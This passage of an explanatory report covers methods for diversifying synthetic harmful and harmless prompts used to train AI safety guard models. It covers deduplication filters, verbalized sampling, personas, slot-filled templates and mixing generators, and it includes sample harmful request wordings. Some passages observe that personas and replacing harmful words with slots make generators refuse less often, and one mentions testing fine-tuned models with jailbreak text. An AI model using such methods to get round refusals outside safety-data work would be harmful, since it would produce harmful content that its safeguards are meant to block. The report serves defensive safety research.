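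The effect of equal quotas for every leaf depends on how finely the list is divided, as equal coverage does. Suppose the listing model divides romance scams into ten leaves and does not divide the other 19 subtypes. With equal quotas for all 29 leaves, romance scams get 345 of the 1,000 prompts, and the effective number, counted over the original 20 subtypes, falls to 13.1. A model probably lists more subtopics for subjects that its training text covers well, so equal leaf quotas could bring back the skew that the tree was meant to remove.

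Dividing the quota from the top down keeps a subtype from getting more prompts just because it has more leaves. If each subtype gets 50 prompts, the ten leaves under romance scams get five each. But a subject with many different subtypes then gets too few prompts for each of them. A developer can correct this by raising any leaf that falls below a minimum, which makes the set somewhat larger.

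## Rejecting near-duplicates and telling the generator what it already has

A quota of 50 payroll fraud prompts doesn't stop the generator from writing the same request 50 times in different words. Developers can compare each new prompt with those already accepted and reject it if it is too close to one. They can also list accepted prompts in the next instruction to the generator and ask for something different. Unlike rejection, which only removes prompts already written, a list can change what the generator writes next.

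### Matching words

*CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing post-training data, offers separate filters for identical texts, shared wording and similar embeddings. The usual method for shared wording is MinHash:

1. Break each prompt into overlapping runs of three words. "Help me write a fake invoice" gives four runs: "help me write", "me write a", "write a fake" and "a fake invoice".
2. Define the overlap between two prompts as the Jaccard similarity of their runs (shared runs divided by distinct runs).
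3. To estimate this cheaply, pass every run through a hash function, which turns text into a random-looking number, and keep only the smallest number for each prompt. Each distinct run is equally likely to produce the smallest number, so two prompts' smallest numbers match with a probability equal to their Jaccard similarity.
4. Repeat with, for example, 128 hash functions. The share of functions on which the prompts match is the estimate.
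5. Split the 128 numbers into 32 bands of four, and compare only prompts that agree on a whole band.

The last step matters because a million prompts form about 500 billion pairs. With $b$ bands of $r$ numbers, two prompts with Jaccard similarity $J$ reach the comparison stage with probability

$$P = 1 - (1 - J^r)^b$$

With 32 bands of four hash values, the program has a 99% chance of comparing two prompts whose similarity is 0.6 and a 5% chance if it is 0.2, so it skips most unrelated pairs.

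In 2024, Rao and colleagues ran MinHash on WildGuard's synthetic harmful prompts, with a threshold of 0.5 on the overlap between three-word sequences. CuratorKIT uses three-character sequences and a default threshold of 0.85. The two thresholds aren't comparable, because unrelated English sentences share many three-character sequences but few three-word ones.

### Matching embeddings

Rejection by embedding compares meaning instead of words. Lingo and Chhajer's system converts each accepted item into a 1,536-dimensional embedding and stores it in a database. It then computes each new candidate's cosine similarity to every stored item and rejects the candidate if any similarity exceeds 0.85. The database persists between sessions, so a developer can stop and resume. Checking every stored item is fast for 1,000 items, but a database of 100,000 or more needs an approximate search.

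The two methods make different mistakes. In this table, the word overlaps are real and the cosine similarities are invented:

| Pair of prompts | Overlap of three-word runs | Cosine similarity | MinHash at 0.5 | Embeddings at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Help me write a fake invoice" and "Draft a bogus bill for me" | 0 | 0.88 | Keeps both | Rejects one |
| "Help me write a fake invoice" and "Help me write a fake prescription" | 0.60 | 0.70 | Rejects one | Keeps both |
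| "Help me write a fake invoice" and "Help me spot a fake invoice" | 0.14 | 0.92 | Keeps both | Rejects one |

MinHash misses the first pair, which is one request in two wordings. The embedding filter misses the shared wording in the second pair, so it would pass a set of 20 different frauds that all open with "Help me write a fake". MinHash detects that repetition but removes a prompt about a different harm, when it would be better to reword one of the prompts.

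*Fine-T2I* (2026), which built a set of prompts for image generators, filtered with embeddings because its model-written prompts often shared a sentence pattern and differed in one critical detail. Filtering by words would have deleted distinct prompts. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) compared embeddings with word overlap on rewritten versions of programming and reasoning problems. In most cases, cosine similarity between embeddings separated the rewritten pairs better.

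### Removing prompts whose wording gives the label away

Both methods compare prompts with each other. *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026), which trains a guard model for Southeast Asian languages on synthetic data, instead removes prompts that can be identified as harmful or safe from their vocabulary alone. The filter targets a pattern also found in WildGuard's data, where safe prompts tend to be questions and harmful ones commands.

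The filter uses a bag-of-words classifier, which looks only at which words a prompt contains and ignores their order. The weight of each word is its local mutual information with the label, the score that identified "how" as a sign of safety in the earlier invented example. Each round has three steps:

1. Calculate the word weights from the current dataset.
2. Predict the label of every prompt from its words, and record how confident the classifier is in the correct label.
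3. Delete the 0.2% of prompts with the highest confidence.

The process repeats for up to 100 rounds, stopping early once the classifier's average confidence is near chance and no longer falling. The researchers cut the data from 1 million to 870,000 examples per language, which implies about 70 rounds at 0.2% a round.

Recalculating the weights each time matters because deleting many questions from the safe prompts makes "how" a weaker clue, and another word may then become the strongest. The procedure reduces phrasing collapse but does little about subtype collapse. Two identical prompts with unrevealing words would both survive, while the only prompt about pension fraud could be removed because it contains the word "fraud". The paper describes the filter as preserving the dataset's coverage, but a developer with few examples of some subtypes should count them before and after filtering.

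### Dynamic Context Evolution

Lingo and Chhajer combined rejection with requests that change from batch to batch, in a system they call Dynamic Context Evolution. It has three parts. One is the embedding filter. Another asks the generator how likely another model would be to propose each idea, and discards any idea rated at 10% or more, a technique adapted from verbalized sampling. The third rewrites the request before every batch to include:

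- the ten most recently accepted ideas, with an instruction not to repeat them
- five ideas from the most crowded regions of the embedding space, as areas to avoid
- the number of accepted ideas in each category, so that the generator can see which are nearly empty

The request also rotates through four instructions for the generator: fill the emptiest categories, reverse the assumptions behind recent ideas, borrow from an unrelated industry, and work under an extreme constraint such as zero cost.

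The main experiments used GPT-5-mini, which wrote 200 batches of five items on each of three harmless subjects. The table gives the collapse rate, the share of late items that nearly duplicate early ones at the 0.85 threshold:

| Subject | Same request every time | Rejection and probability filter | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainable packaging | 4.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Creative writing prompts | 8.4% | 0% | 0% |
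| Exam questions | 34.0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros are close to automatic, because the filter rejects everything above 0.85, the same threshold used to count repeats. Lingo and Chhajer measured the packaging ideas again with a different embedding model, and the full system still had no repeats. But with that model only 0.8% of the unfiltered ideas counted as repeats, so there was little for the check to detect.

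Clustering gives a better idea of breadth, because the filter doesn't fix the answer in advance. The researchers ran HDBSCAN on the packaging ideas with a minimum cluster size of 5:

| Method | Clusters after 200 batches |
|---|---|
| Same request every time | 2 |
| Rejection and probability filter | 2 |
| Rejection alone | 9 |
| Changing requests alone | 17 |
| Full system | 18 |
| Rejection and changing requests | 19 |

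All three methods that changed the requests produced 17 to 19 clusters, whether or not they also rejected near-duplicates. Changing the requests without rejecting near-duplicates gave a collapse rate of 2.8%. So changing the requests seems to account for nearly all the added breadth, while rejection seems to remove the remaining repeats.

The differences among the other methods are less certain. Repeating the experiment with the same request gave 2, 14 and 17 clusters in three runs, so the single run of rejection alone, with 9, falls inside the range of doing nothing. The full system gave 18, 18 and 17. Its advantage on average also depends on the minimum cluster size:

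| Minimum cluster size | Same request every time | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32.7 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 11.0 | 17.7 |
| 7 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 5.0 |

When the minimum group size is 3, the ranking reverses. Lingo and Chhajer think the smaller minimum splits repetitive output into many small groups, which is plausible. But a developer would need a small minimum to find rare subtypes, so the reversal deserves attention.

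They also measured how well each method kept producing new ideas. For each idea, they multiplied how unlikely the generator rated it by its distance from the nearest earlier idea, then compared the last batch with the first. The full system retained 23.6% of its initial score and the unchanging request retained 20.4% (p = 0.50). With only three pairs of runs, the test they used can't give a p-value below 0.25 even if one method scores higher in every pair, so the experiment could not have shown a significant gain.

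The evidence that changing the request wastes fewer calls is firmer. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the packaging ideas, the embedding filter rejected 30.1% of them if the request stayed the same and 11.0% if it changed. The full system cost about $0.50 to $0.60 per 1,000 candidates, nearly all of it for generation.

### What rejection can't add

Suppose that in the running example, each subtype can have only 40 prompts before any new one is too similar to an earlier one. Rejection then keeps 40 of the 180 prompts in each common subtype and all six or seven in each rare one, which is about 300 of the 1,000 fraud prompts. The effective number of subtypes rises from 7.7 to 13.6.

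The effective number rose only because the developer threw away 700 prompts about other things, and the set still has only six or seven about payroll fraud. To collect 40, the developer would have to generate about 6,000 prompts, of which the filter would keep about 800. Even that won't work if the generator gives a subtype almost no probability.

Rejecting near-duplicates may not reduce the number of prompts in common subtypes. The filter limits how similar two prompts can be, which is only loosely related to how many prompts concern one kind of fraud. For example, a thousand invoice fraud prompts with pairwise similarities of 0.84 would all pass a threshold of 0.85.

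Generating more candidates and filtering them afterwards has the same weakness. Lingo and Chhajer pooled 3,010 packaging ideas from three runs and removed the near-duplicates. The collapse rate fell to zero, but the pool kept 21.6% of its initial score for new ideas, while the full system kept an average of 23.6% with a third as many candidates.

The result also depends on the order in which the program checks the prompts. Suppose prompt B has a similarity of 0.88 to both A and C, while A and C have a similarity of 0.75. With a threshold of 0.85, a program that checks A first keeps A and C and rejects B. One that checks B first keeps only B. Generators tend to write the stock versions of a scheme early, so the filter will usually keep those and may reject less typical versions that come later. Developers who filter after generation can reduce this effect by running the filter in several random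 orders and keeping the largest set.

### What to tell the generator

Listing earlier output in the request can work very well on a small scale. *NoveltyBench* (2025) kept all of a model's previous answers in the conversation and asked for a different one each time. All three models it tested then roughly matched the variety of human writers. Rephrasing the question or telling the model to be original helped only slightly. A developer who wants 50,000 prompts can't put them all in every request and has to choose which ones to include.

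A fixed list of things to avoid seems to be a poor choice. In the stories collected by Mozo Quesada and colleagues, new favourites replaced the banned names, and the bans cut the share of names that appear in real civil registries by more than half. A running count worked better. The model writes a story with blanks for the names, then proposes five sets of names. A program scores each name by how often it appeared in the model's earlier stories or in the current run, whichever is higher, and favours sets with low scores. The chance that two characters share a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%. Most of the improvement came from asking for several sets with stated probabilities, which cut repetition by 89%. Adding the counter raised the reduction to 95%.

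A program can count names by reading the text, but counting kinds of fraud requires labelling each prompt first. Lingo and Chhajer let the generator name the categories itself, and it produced 707 different labels for 950 packaging ideas. Nearly every category therefore looked empty, and the instruction to fill the emptiest ones had the lowest acceptance rate of the four, at 90.8%. The same could happen with fraud if the generator labelled one prompt "payroll fraud", the next "salary fraud" and the next "wage deception".

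A prepared list avoids this. SEA-Guard uses fixed lists of 7 countries, 53 topics, 8 kinds of request and 3 safety labels. Before each round of generation, a program picks a combination, choosing each value with probability inversely proportional to how often it already appears in the data. If the set had 180 invoice prompts and 6 payroll prompts, payroll fraud would be 30 times as likely as invoice fraud to be picked next. The leaves of a fraud tree could serve as the list.

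*Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (Ibrahim, Azad and Baten, 2026) compares showing models earlier outputs with planning directions in advance. The researchers asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for stories, slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects, 150 per task. In the first method, every call included the same three earlier outputs, chosen to represent the range so far, and an instruction to differ from them. In the second, each call included its own earlier output and two others. In the third, a single planning call listed five broad directions, and the researchers divided the 150 requests equally among those directions.

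Planning spread the outputs over more regions of the embedding space than the shared list did. On a 0-to-1 scale of how evenly outputs fill those regions, planning scored 0.22 higher than plain requests, and the shared list scored 0.09 higher. Both methods included an instruction to stand out from other answers. Giving each call different earlier outputs worked about as well as planning for GPT-5.4, but it used 3.7 times as many tokens as plain requests, compared with 1.6 times for planning.

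These were short creative tasks, and 150 outputs are few compared with a safety training set. Still, the results suggest that a developer should plan the subtypes first, then show the generator a list of the earlier prompts within each subtype, since 50 short prompts can fit in a single request.

### Choosing a threshold

Many developers set the cosine threshold at 0.85 by convention. *GSM-SEM* (2026), which generates variations of maths problems, justifies 0.85 as a widely recognised value, and some of the research it cites in support dates from 2003 and 2011, before today's embedding models existed. But the same threshold can give very different results with another embedding model. Switching embedding models lowered the measured collapse rate of Lingo and Chhajer's unfiltered packaging ideas from 4.0% to 0.8%.

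They also tried four thresholds with the full system on packaging:

| Threshold | Ideas accepted, out of 1,000 | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 869 | 0% |
| 0.85 | 950 | 0% |
| 0.90 | 994 | 0% |
| 0.95 | 999 | 2.5% |

To test whether stricter filtering helps a trained model, Lingo and Chhajer trained DeBERTa, a small text classifier, to predict each idea's category, using 80% of the accepted ideas for training and the rest for testing. On exam questions, raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.90 increased the training set from 54 to 164 examples and the F1 score from 12.7% to 44.9%. On packaging, the same change lowered F1 from 30.5% to 14.2%. They conclude that the threshold should vary by subject, and that the exam classifier had too little training data at 0.85.

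The threshold can't be the whole explanation. At 0.85 the system accepted 919 of 1,000 exam questions, so a looser filter could have admitted at most 81 more, yet the set used for training and testing grew by 137. The classifier used only categories with at least ten examples, so most of the accepted questions were probably left out because they were spread across too many small categories. The two runs must have differed in both their labels and their number of questions. The packaging comparison has a similar flaw, because the classifier had to choose among 9 categories at 0.85 and 22 at 0.90.

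The test also favours repetition. The classifier trained on exam questions generated with the unchanging request scored 83.8%, far above the other methods. It had 355 training examples, but its test questions came from the same repetitive pool, so many were probably near-copies of its training questions. The developer of a guard model would need test prompts from another source, preferably people.

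A developer can base the similarity threshold on human-written prompts instead of convention. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), which built a test for Russian-speaking models, measured the similarity between expert-written instructions and set each task type's threshold at the 95th percentile. This allows more similarity in tasks whose instructions naturally resemble each other.

A threshold at the 95th percentile of similarity across all pairs would be too strict for a growing store of fraud prompts, because the program compares each new prompt with many others. If a new prompt has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold against any one stored prompt, and the comparisons are independent, it has a 92% chance of exceeding it against at least one of 50. A developer would do better to measure the similarity between each human-written prompt and its nearest neighbour, and set the threshold at the 95th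 percentile of those figures. This would reject about 5% of prompts as varied as the human ones, when the store is the same size as the human-written set.

### Pairs that differ by one word

Safety data deliberately includes harmful and harmless prompts that resemble each other, and an embedding filter tends to delete these pairs. XSTest's "how to kill a Python process?", which Islam and Surdeanu quote, is harmless because of its last two words. WildGuard's training data has a harmless question about the safest ways to strike a matchstick. "Help me write a fake invoice" and "Help me spot a fake invoice" differ by one verb.

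If the developer keeps all accepted prompts in one store, the filter may reject whichever prompt in such a pair arrives second. This can also unbalance the labels. If a generator writes the harmful prompt first and its harmless counterpart second, as it might in a pipeline like HaloGuard's, most of the prompts the filter rejects would be harmless ones.

The simplest fix is to keep a separate store for each label and compare harmful prompts only with other harmful prompts. A separate store for each leaf would also keep "fake invoice" prompts from being rejected for resembling "fake prescription" prompts, and vice versa, but a request that fits two leaves could then enter the set twice. The developer can still compare prompts across stores and have a person read the closest matches. If two prompts mean the same thing but have opposite labels, one is mislabelled, and if prompts from two leaves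 keep matching, the leaves probably describe the same fraud.

SEA-Guard's filter is less likely to delete these pairs. If half the prompts are harmful and every harmful prompt has a harmless twin, the words the twins share appear equally often under both labels, so their local mutual information is zero. The classifier can use only the verb to predict the label, and if "write" and "spot" each appear in both kinds of prompt elsewhere in the data, the verb helps very little, so the filter keeps both prompts.

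## Changing the wording of the request or the generator itself

Besides filtering prompts, developers can change what the generator writes by asking it for candidate prompts with their probabilities, giving it a character to play, or filling in templates. They can also retrain the generator or use several generators.

Changing the sampling settings has a limited effect, as the temperature tests showed. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also measured how much a better filter would increase diversity. A judge model marked the tokens that could lead to sensible text, and the generator chose its first two tokens only from those, then continued as usual. Diversity, measured with embeddings, rose from 0.25 to 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary filter. Judging every possible token takes far too much compute for routine use, but the result suggests that a text's first words determine much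 of what follows, and a developer can influence those words through the request with little extra compute.

### Asking for several candidates with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues attribute repetitive output partly to raters' preference for familiar text. In their remedy, verbalized sampling, the developer asks the model for five responses, each with a numeric probability. The developer also tells the model to sample at random, either from all possible responses or only from those with a probability below 0.10. The developer can then keep all five or draw one at random, weighted by the stated probabilities.

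One argument is that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request. A request for one joke gets a stock joke, while a request for a distribution of jokes gets a varied set, because that is the typical response to such a request. This explains why asking for several jokes helps. It is less clear why also asking for their probabilities should help, so the useful comparison is with a plain request for a list of five jokes.

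| Test | One at a time | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, variety as rated by people (1 to 4) | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, same scale | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, same scale | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Maths accuracy after training on the output | 30.6% | 34.3% | 36.1% |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for a list. For poems and stories, most of it came from the probabilities.

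The maths test is the most relevant to safety data because it measured whether more varied data improved a trained model. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition questions for each style of request, and the researchers trained three small Qwen models on them. The models averaged 32.8% before this training, and training on questions requested one at a time lowered that average. Training on questions requested with probabilities gave higher scores than training on questions from plain lists in all six pairings of generator and trained model, although the gap was under half a percentage point in two of them.

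Zhang and colleagues also report that verbalized sampling increased diversity in creative writing by 1.6 to 2.1 times over direct requests. They measured diversity by average cosine similarity, which is a weak measure of coverage. Diversity increased more in larger models than in small ones. The basic method lowered writing quality somewhat, but less so in larger models.

For fraud prompts, the stated probability could refer to the exact wording, which is always extremely unlikely, or to the subtype, which for invoice fraud is 18% in the running example. If the generator gives the probability of the wording, every prompt is below 0.10 and the limit excludes nothing. A developer can avoid this by asking for the names of subtypes with their probabilities. But a developer who then gives every subtype an equal quota no longer needs the probabilities.

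### Whether the stated probabilities are accurate

Zhang and colleagues averaged Claude 4 Sonnet's probabilities for American states over ten trials, and the averages were accurate. A single list can be much less accurate.

Arabi and colleagues tested single lists from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using distributions described in the request, such as the highest of several dice. They measured error by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make two distributions equal. The median list was 0.71 away from the described distribution. Verbalized sampling reduced the error in the model's samples only from 0.589 to 0.518, or about 12%. The model was very small, and Zhang and colleagues found larger gains in larger models, so a current generator can probably do better.

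*No Single Best Model for Diversity* compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for every possible answer to simple questions. Within 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers with the plain request and 87% when it also had to give probabilities. Adding probabilities raised a small Llama model's coverage from 92% to 94%. Zhang and colleagues' original wording of verbalized sampling covered less than the plain request with both models, 78% for GPT-4o and 89% for Llama.

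Both findings may be right, because the tasks differ. A model can list 100 short names in one call, so there is little need for another way to prevent repetition. It can't write 100 good stories in one call, and Zhang and colleagues found that quality falls with too many items per call. This suggests making one long list of fraud subtypes first, then writing the prompts in small batches.

Inaccurate probabilities may still be useful, since an instruction to give unlikely answers can push a generator away from its most frequent ones. There is less evidence for using the probabilities as a filter. When Lingo and Chhajer filtered packaging ideas by stated probability as well as similarity, the ideas formed no more clusters than unfiltered ones.

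### Training the generator to match a chosen mix

Arabi and colleagues conclude that prompting can't fully correct a model whose underlying probabilities are wrong, so they retrain it. Their method has the model answer one request many times, 64 in the main experiments, and rewards each answer according to how rare it is in the group:

$$A_i = 2\,\bigl(q(x_i) - \hat{p}_{-i}(x_i)\bigr)$$

Here $x_i$ is the outcome of answer $i$, $q(x_i)$ is the share that outcome should have, and $\hat{p}_{-i}(x_i)$ is its share among the other 63 answers. Suppose each of the 20 kinds of fraud should have 5%, and 12 of 64 prompts concern invoice fraud. For each of those 12, 11 of the other 63 prompts (17.5%) also concern invoice fraud, so its reward is 2 × (0.05 − 0.175), or −0.25. If only one prompt concerns payroll fraud, its reward is 2 × (0.05 − 0), or +0.10. Training then makes invoice fraud less likely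 and payroll fraud more likely.

Scoring the group as a whole teaches the model nothing. The training method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so if all 64 answers have the same score, the result is always zero.

Before training, the small model gave heads a 67.8% chance on a coin whose true chance of heads was 0.5%. After training, it gave heads a 4.1% chance. On kinds of distribution not included in training, its sampling error fell from 0.589 to 0.376, with almost no loss on tests of general ability. Training the model directly on the correct probabilities instead left a slightly higher error of 0.406 and lowered its score on a test of general knowledge by ten points.

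Nobody in that study trained a model to vary free text. For fraud, a second model would have to label the subtype of every prompt, and a main run involves about 154,000 answers. A subtype also has to appear before it can earn a reward. In the running example, a given rare subtype would appear in only about one in three groups of 64, so progress would be slow at first. Still, the method needs only a list of target shares, whereas the fine-tuning that Skobelev and colleagues used to correct survey answers needs thousands of examples that already have the right mix, which most developers don't have for fraud.

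### Giving the generator a character to play

Personas add variety from outside the model. In *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) used them to write harmful comments for Reddit discussion threads, so they could test systems that detect such comments.

Each persona combines an identity and a harmful strategy, paired at random. The identity includes a biography, interests, knowledge and usual comment length. GPT-4o writes it from a real thread and one to three subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) drawn at random from 30,472 names. The strategy, such as raising a sensitive subject to shock people, comes with a description and examples. The generator then writes a comment in that character. Three generators each wrote 3,000 comments with personas.

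The researchers measured wording in three ways. Self-BLEU is the overlap between each comment's word sequences and those of the others, so a lower score means more variety. Vocabulary is the number of distinct words, and the type-token ratio divides that by the total number of words. To measure content, GPT-4o sorted the comments into types of harm, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the mix. This table shows each score without personas and then with them:

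| Generator | Self-BLEU | Type-token ratio | Vocabulary | Entropy of harm types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.88 → 1.70 | 0.039 → 0.051 | 4,044 → 6,776 | 2.25 → 2.70 |
| DeepSeek-Llama 70B | 1.75 → 1.21 | 0.065 → 0.076 | 4,394 → 6,890 | 2.60 → 2.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.26 → 1.52 | 0.078 → 0.066 | 4,707 → 6,902 | 2.49 → 2.77 |

Llama gained the most. GPT-4o's type-token ratio got worse, probably because its comments grew from about 60,000 words in total to about 105,000 (calculated by dividing vocabulary by the ratio). The ratio falls as text gets longer because common words recur. Longer text also has a larger vocabulary, so part of the vocabulary gain comes from length.

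The rise in entropy is less impressive than it looks, because the program assigned each comment a strategy drawn at random from six, which works like a quota for each leaf. The identities probably explain more of the change in topic and style.

A second experiment used four categories of abuse as the strategies. GPT-4o's output contained 152 distinct words without personas and 2,152 with them. The output without personas was only about 400 words long in total, presumably because GPT-4o refused most of the requests, so personas may reduce refusals as well as increase variety.

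Lee and colleagues then compared their comments with eight fixed benchmarks of hate speech, abuse and trolling. They reduced the embeddings to two dimensions and measured the area of the smallest convex shape enclosing each set's points. Their comments covered an area of 152, compared with 54 to 135 for the benchmarks. By average cosine distance, their comments ranked third at 0.920, behind two collections of trolling comments at 0.932 and 0.923.

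The area is an unreliable measure because a few outlying comments can enlarge the outline, and reducing the data to two dimensions distorts distances. Some of the benchmarks are deliberately narrow, including one that covers only hate speech about COVID-19. The comparison also leaves out comments written without personas, so it doesn't show how much of the spread came from the varied Reddit threads.

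Requests to an assistant have no thread to supply a topic, so a persona would have to supply more of it. A persona who runs a payroll department might lead the generator to payroll fraud, while one with a vague biography might lead it back to invoices. If the generator invents the personas, it may return the same few characters, so random draws from an official list of occupations would be safer. The nearest evidence on safety prompts is TRIDENT-Core, which was generated from invented characters and was the broadest set in Wu and colleagues' comparison. But the researchers also divided the work among 14 domains, so the set's breadth can't be credited to the characters alone.

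### Filling slots in existing prompts

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, start from existing harmful prompts and vary their details. They used 200 prompts from HarmBench and 2,500 from WildGuard's training data. The steps are:

1. A model finds the words that make a prompt harmful and replaces them with a labelled slot, such as one for an illicit substance.
2. A judge model checks that the template still makes sense.
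3. The generator translates the template and writes two paraphrases of it.
4. The generator fills each of the three templates five times, which gives up to 15 harmful prompts per original in each language.
5. A judge checks every finished prompt.

The generator refuses less often when the harmful words are replaced with slots. Filling the same slots with harmless words produces matching harmless prompts, which makes it harder for a guard model to rely on sentence form. This process turned 2,500 prompts into about 1.8 million in 44 languages.

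The harmful slots received more than 2.8 million distinct entities, about seven for every ten fills, and no entity made up more than 1% of a language's harmful fills.

These figures show only that the generator used many different names. If a template asks for a fake invoice from a named company, five companies give five distinct fills out of five, but all five prompts concern invoice fraud. Filling slots adds prompts without changing the mix of subtypes in the original set. For example, 100 fraud prompts drawn from the collapsed generator cover about 12 subtypes, with an effective number of about 6.9. Writing 15 versions of each gives 1,500 prompts with the same number of subtypes and the same effective number.

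The exception is a slot whose word determines the subtype. If a template asks for a fake document and the slot names the document, the fills could be an invoice, a payslip and a charity appeal, which belong to three kinds of fraud. Counting distinct fills doesn't show whether the subtype varies, so someone has to label the finished prompts by subtype.

Neuwinger and colleagues also found that adding variations of the same prompt brought diminishing gains beyond three templates per prompt or five fills per template. They put all versions of one original on the same side of the split between training and testing, so that a guard is not tested on close variants of its training prompts.

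The harmless versions need checking. In 600 judgments covering 11 languages, fluent raters agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones, often because a softened request still read as harmful. A guard model trained on those labels would learn to let some harmful requests through.

The researchers report that training on the data made models more resistant to attack and less likely to refuse harmless requests in languages other than English. This is direct evidence from safety training, but language, local detail and wording all changed together, so the results can't be attributed to wording alone.

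### Mixing several generators

Different models may repeat different kinds of prompts, so a mixture of models could produce a wider range than any one of them. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested this idea on answers instead of prompts. They took a public set of human-written questions and answers and had either one model or four write new answers. They then fine-tuned Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on the results.

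The main measure was perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text hard to predict. The original 8-billion-parameter model scored 1.30 on its own answers, 1.26 on answers from the version trained on one source, and 1.38 on answers from the version trained on four. After training on human answers, the score was 2.68, so mixing generators recovered only a small part of the variety that human text brought. Variety of meaning barely changed. The questions were fixed, which left the generators little freedom over content, so generators that choose what a prompt is about could differ more.

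Other evidence suggests that different models tend to give similar answers to the same request, although much of that similarity comes from the answers being about the same subject. In the tests of metaphors about time, Llama, OLMo and Qwen had only two most common metaphors between them.

What a mixture gains depends on this overlap. Suppose two generators each write half the fraud prompts, and each gives 18% to five favourite subtypes and about 0.67% to each of the other 15:

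| Favourites the two generators share | Effective number of subtypes |
|---|---|
| All five | 7.7 |
| Four | 8.5 |
| Two | 10.4 |
| None | 12.8 |

Four generators whose most common subtypes did not overlap would reach 20, the maximum. Developers can check the overlap before paying for a mixture by requesting 100 fraud prompts from each model and comparing the most common subtypes. Model size is a poor guide to which models to add. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that larger models were only slightly better at ranking sensible next tokens above nonsensical ones, and that GPT-5.5 kept naming Valparaíso when they asked for a random city.

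Mixing generators can also affect safety. Schaffelder and Gatt gave their fine-tuned models harmful questions combined with jailbreak text and counted the responses that were both harmful and well written. Using several small generators seemed to reduce this risk compared with using one. But when the 70-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on data from several generators, the number of such responses rose with the generators' size. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that differences in large models' safety behavior give the trained model conflicting signals, but they can't separate this from other differences between the generators. A developer training an assistant could mix generators for the prompts and still use one source for the responses.

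### What each method changes and costs

The costs below are for 1,000 fraud prompts, compared with 200 plain calls that each return five.

| Method | Subtype or phrasing | Extra cost | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized sampling | Both, if the generator varies the subtype within a batch | None if the developer keeps all five candidates, or 1,000 calls if only one | Stories, jokes, factual lists and maths questions |
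| Training to match a mix | Subtype | About one GPU-hour for a very small model, plus some 154,000 labels | Dice, coins and opinion surveys |
| Personas | Phrasing and topic, and subtype if the persona includes one | Up to 2,000 calls, with one for each persona and one for each prompt | Harmful online comments, not requests to an assistant |
| Slot-filled templates | Phrasing and details, and subtype only if the slot decides it | About 67 original prompts, and a judge's check of all 1,000 results | Harmful and harmless prompts, including safety training |
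| Several generators | Phrasing, and subtype if their favourites differ | No more calls, but a separate check of each model's refusals and favourites | Answers to ordinary questions, with a safety test of the trained models |
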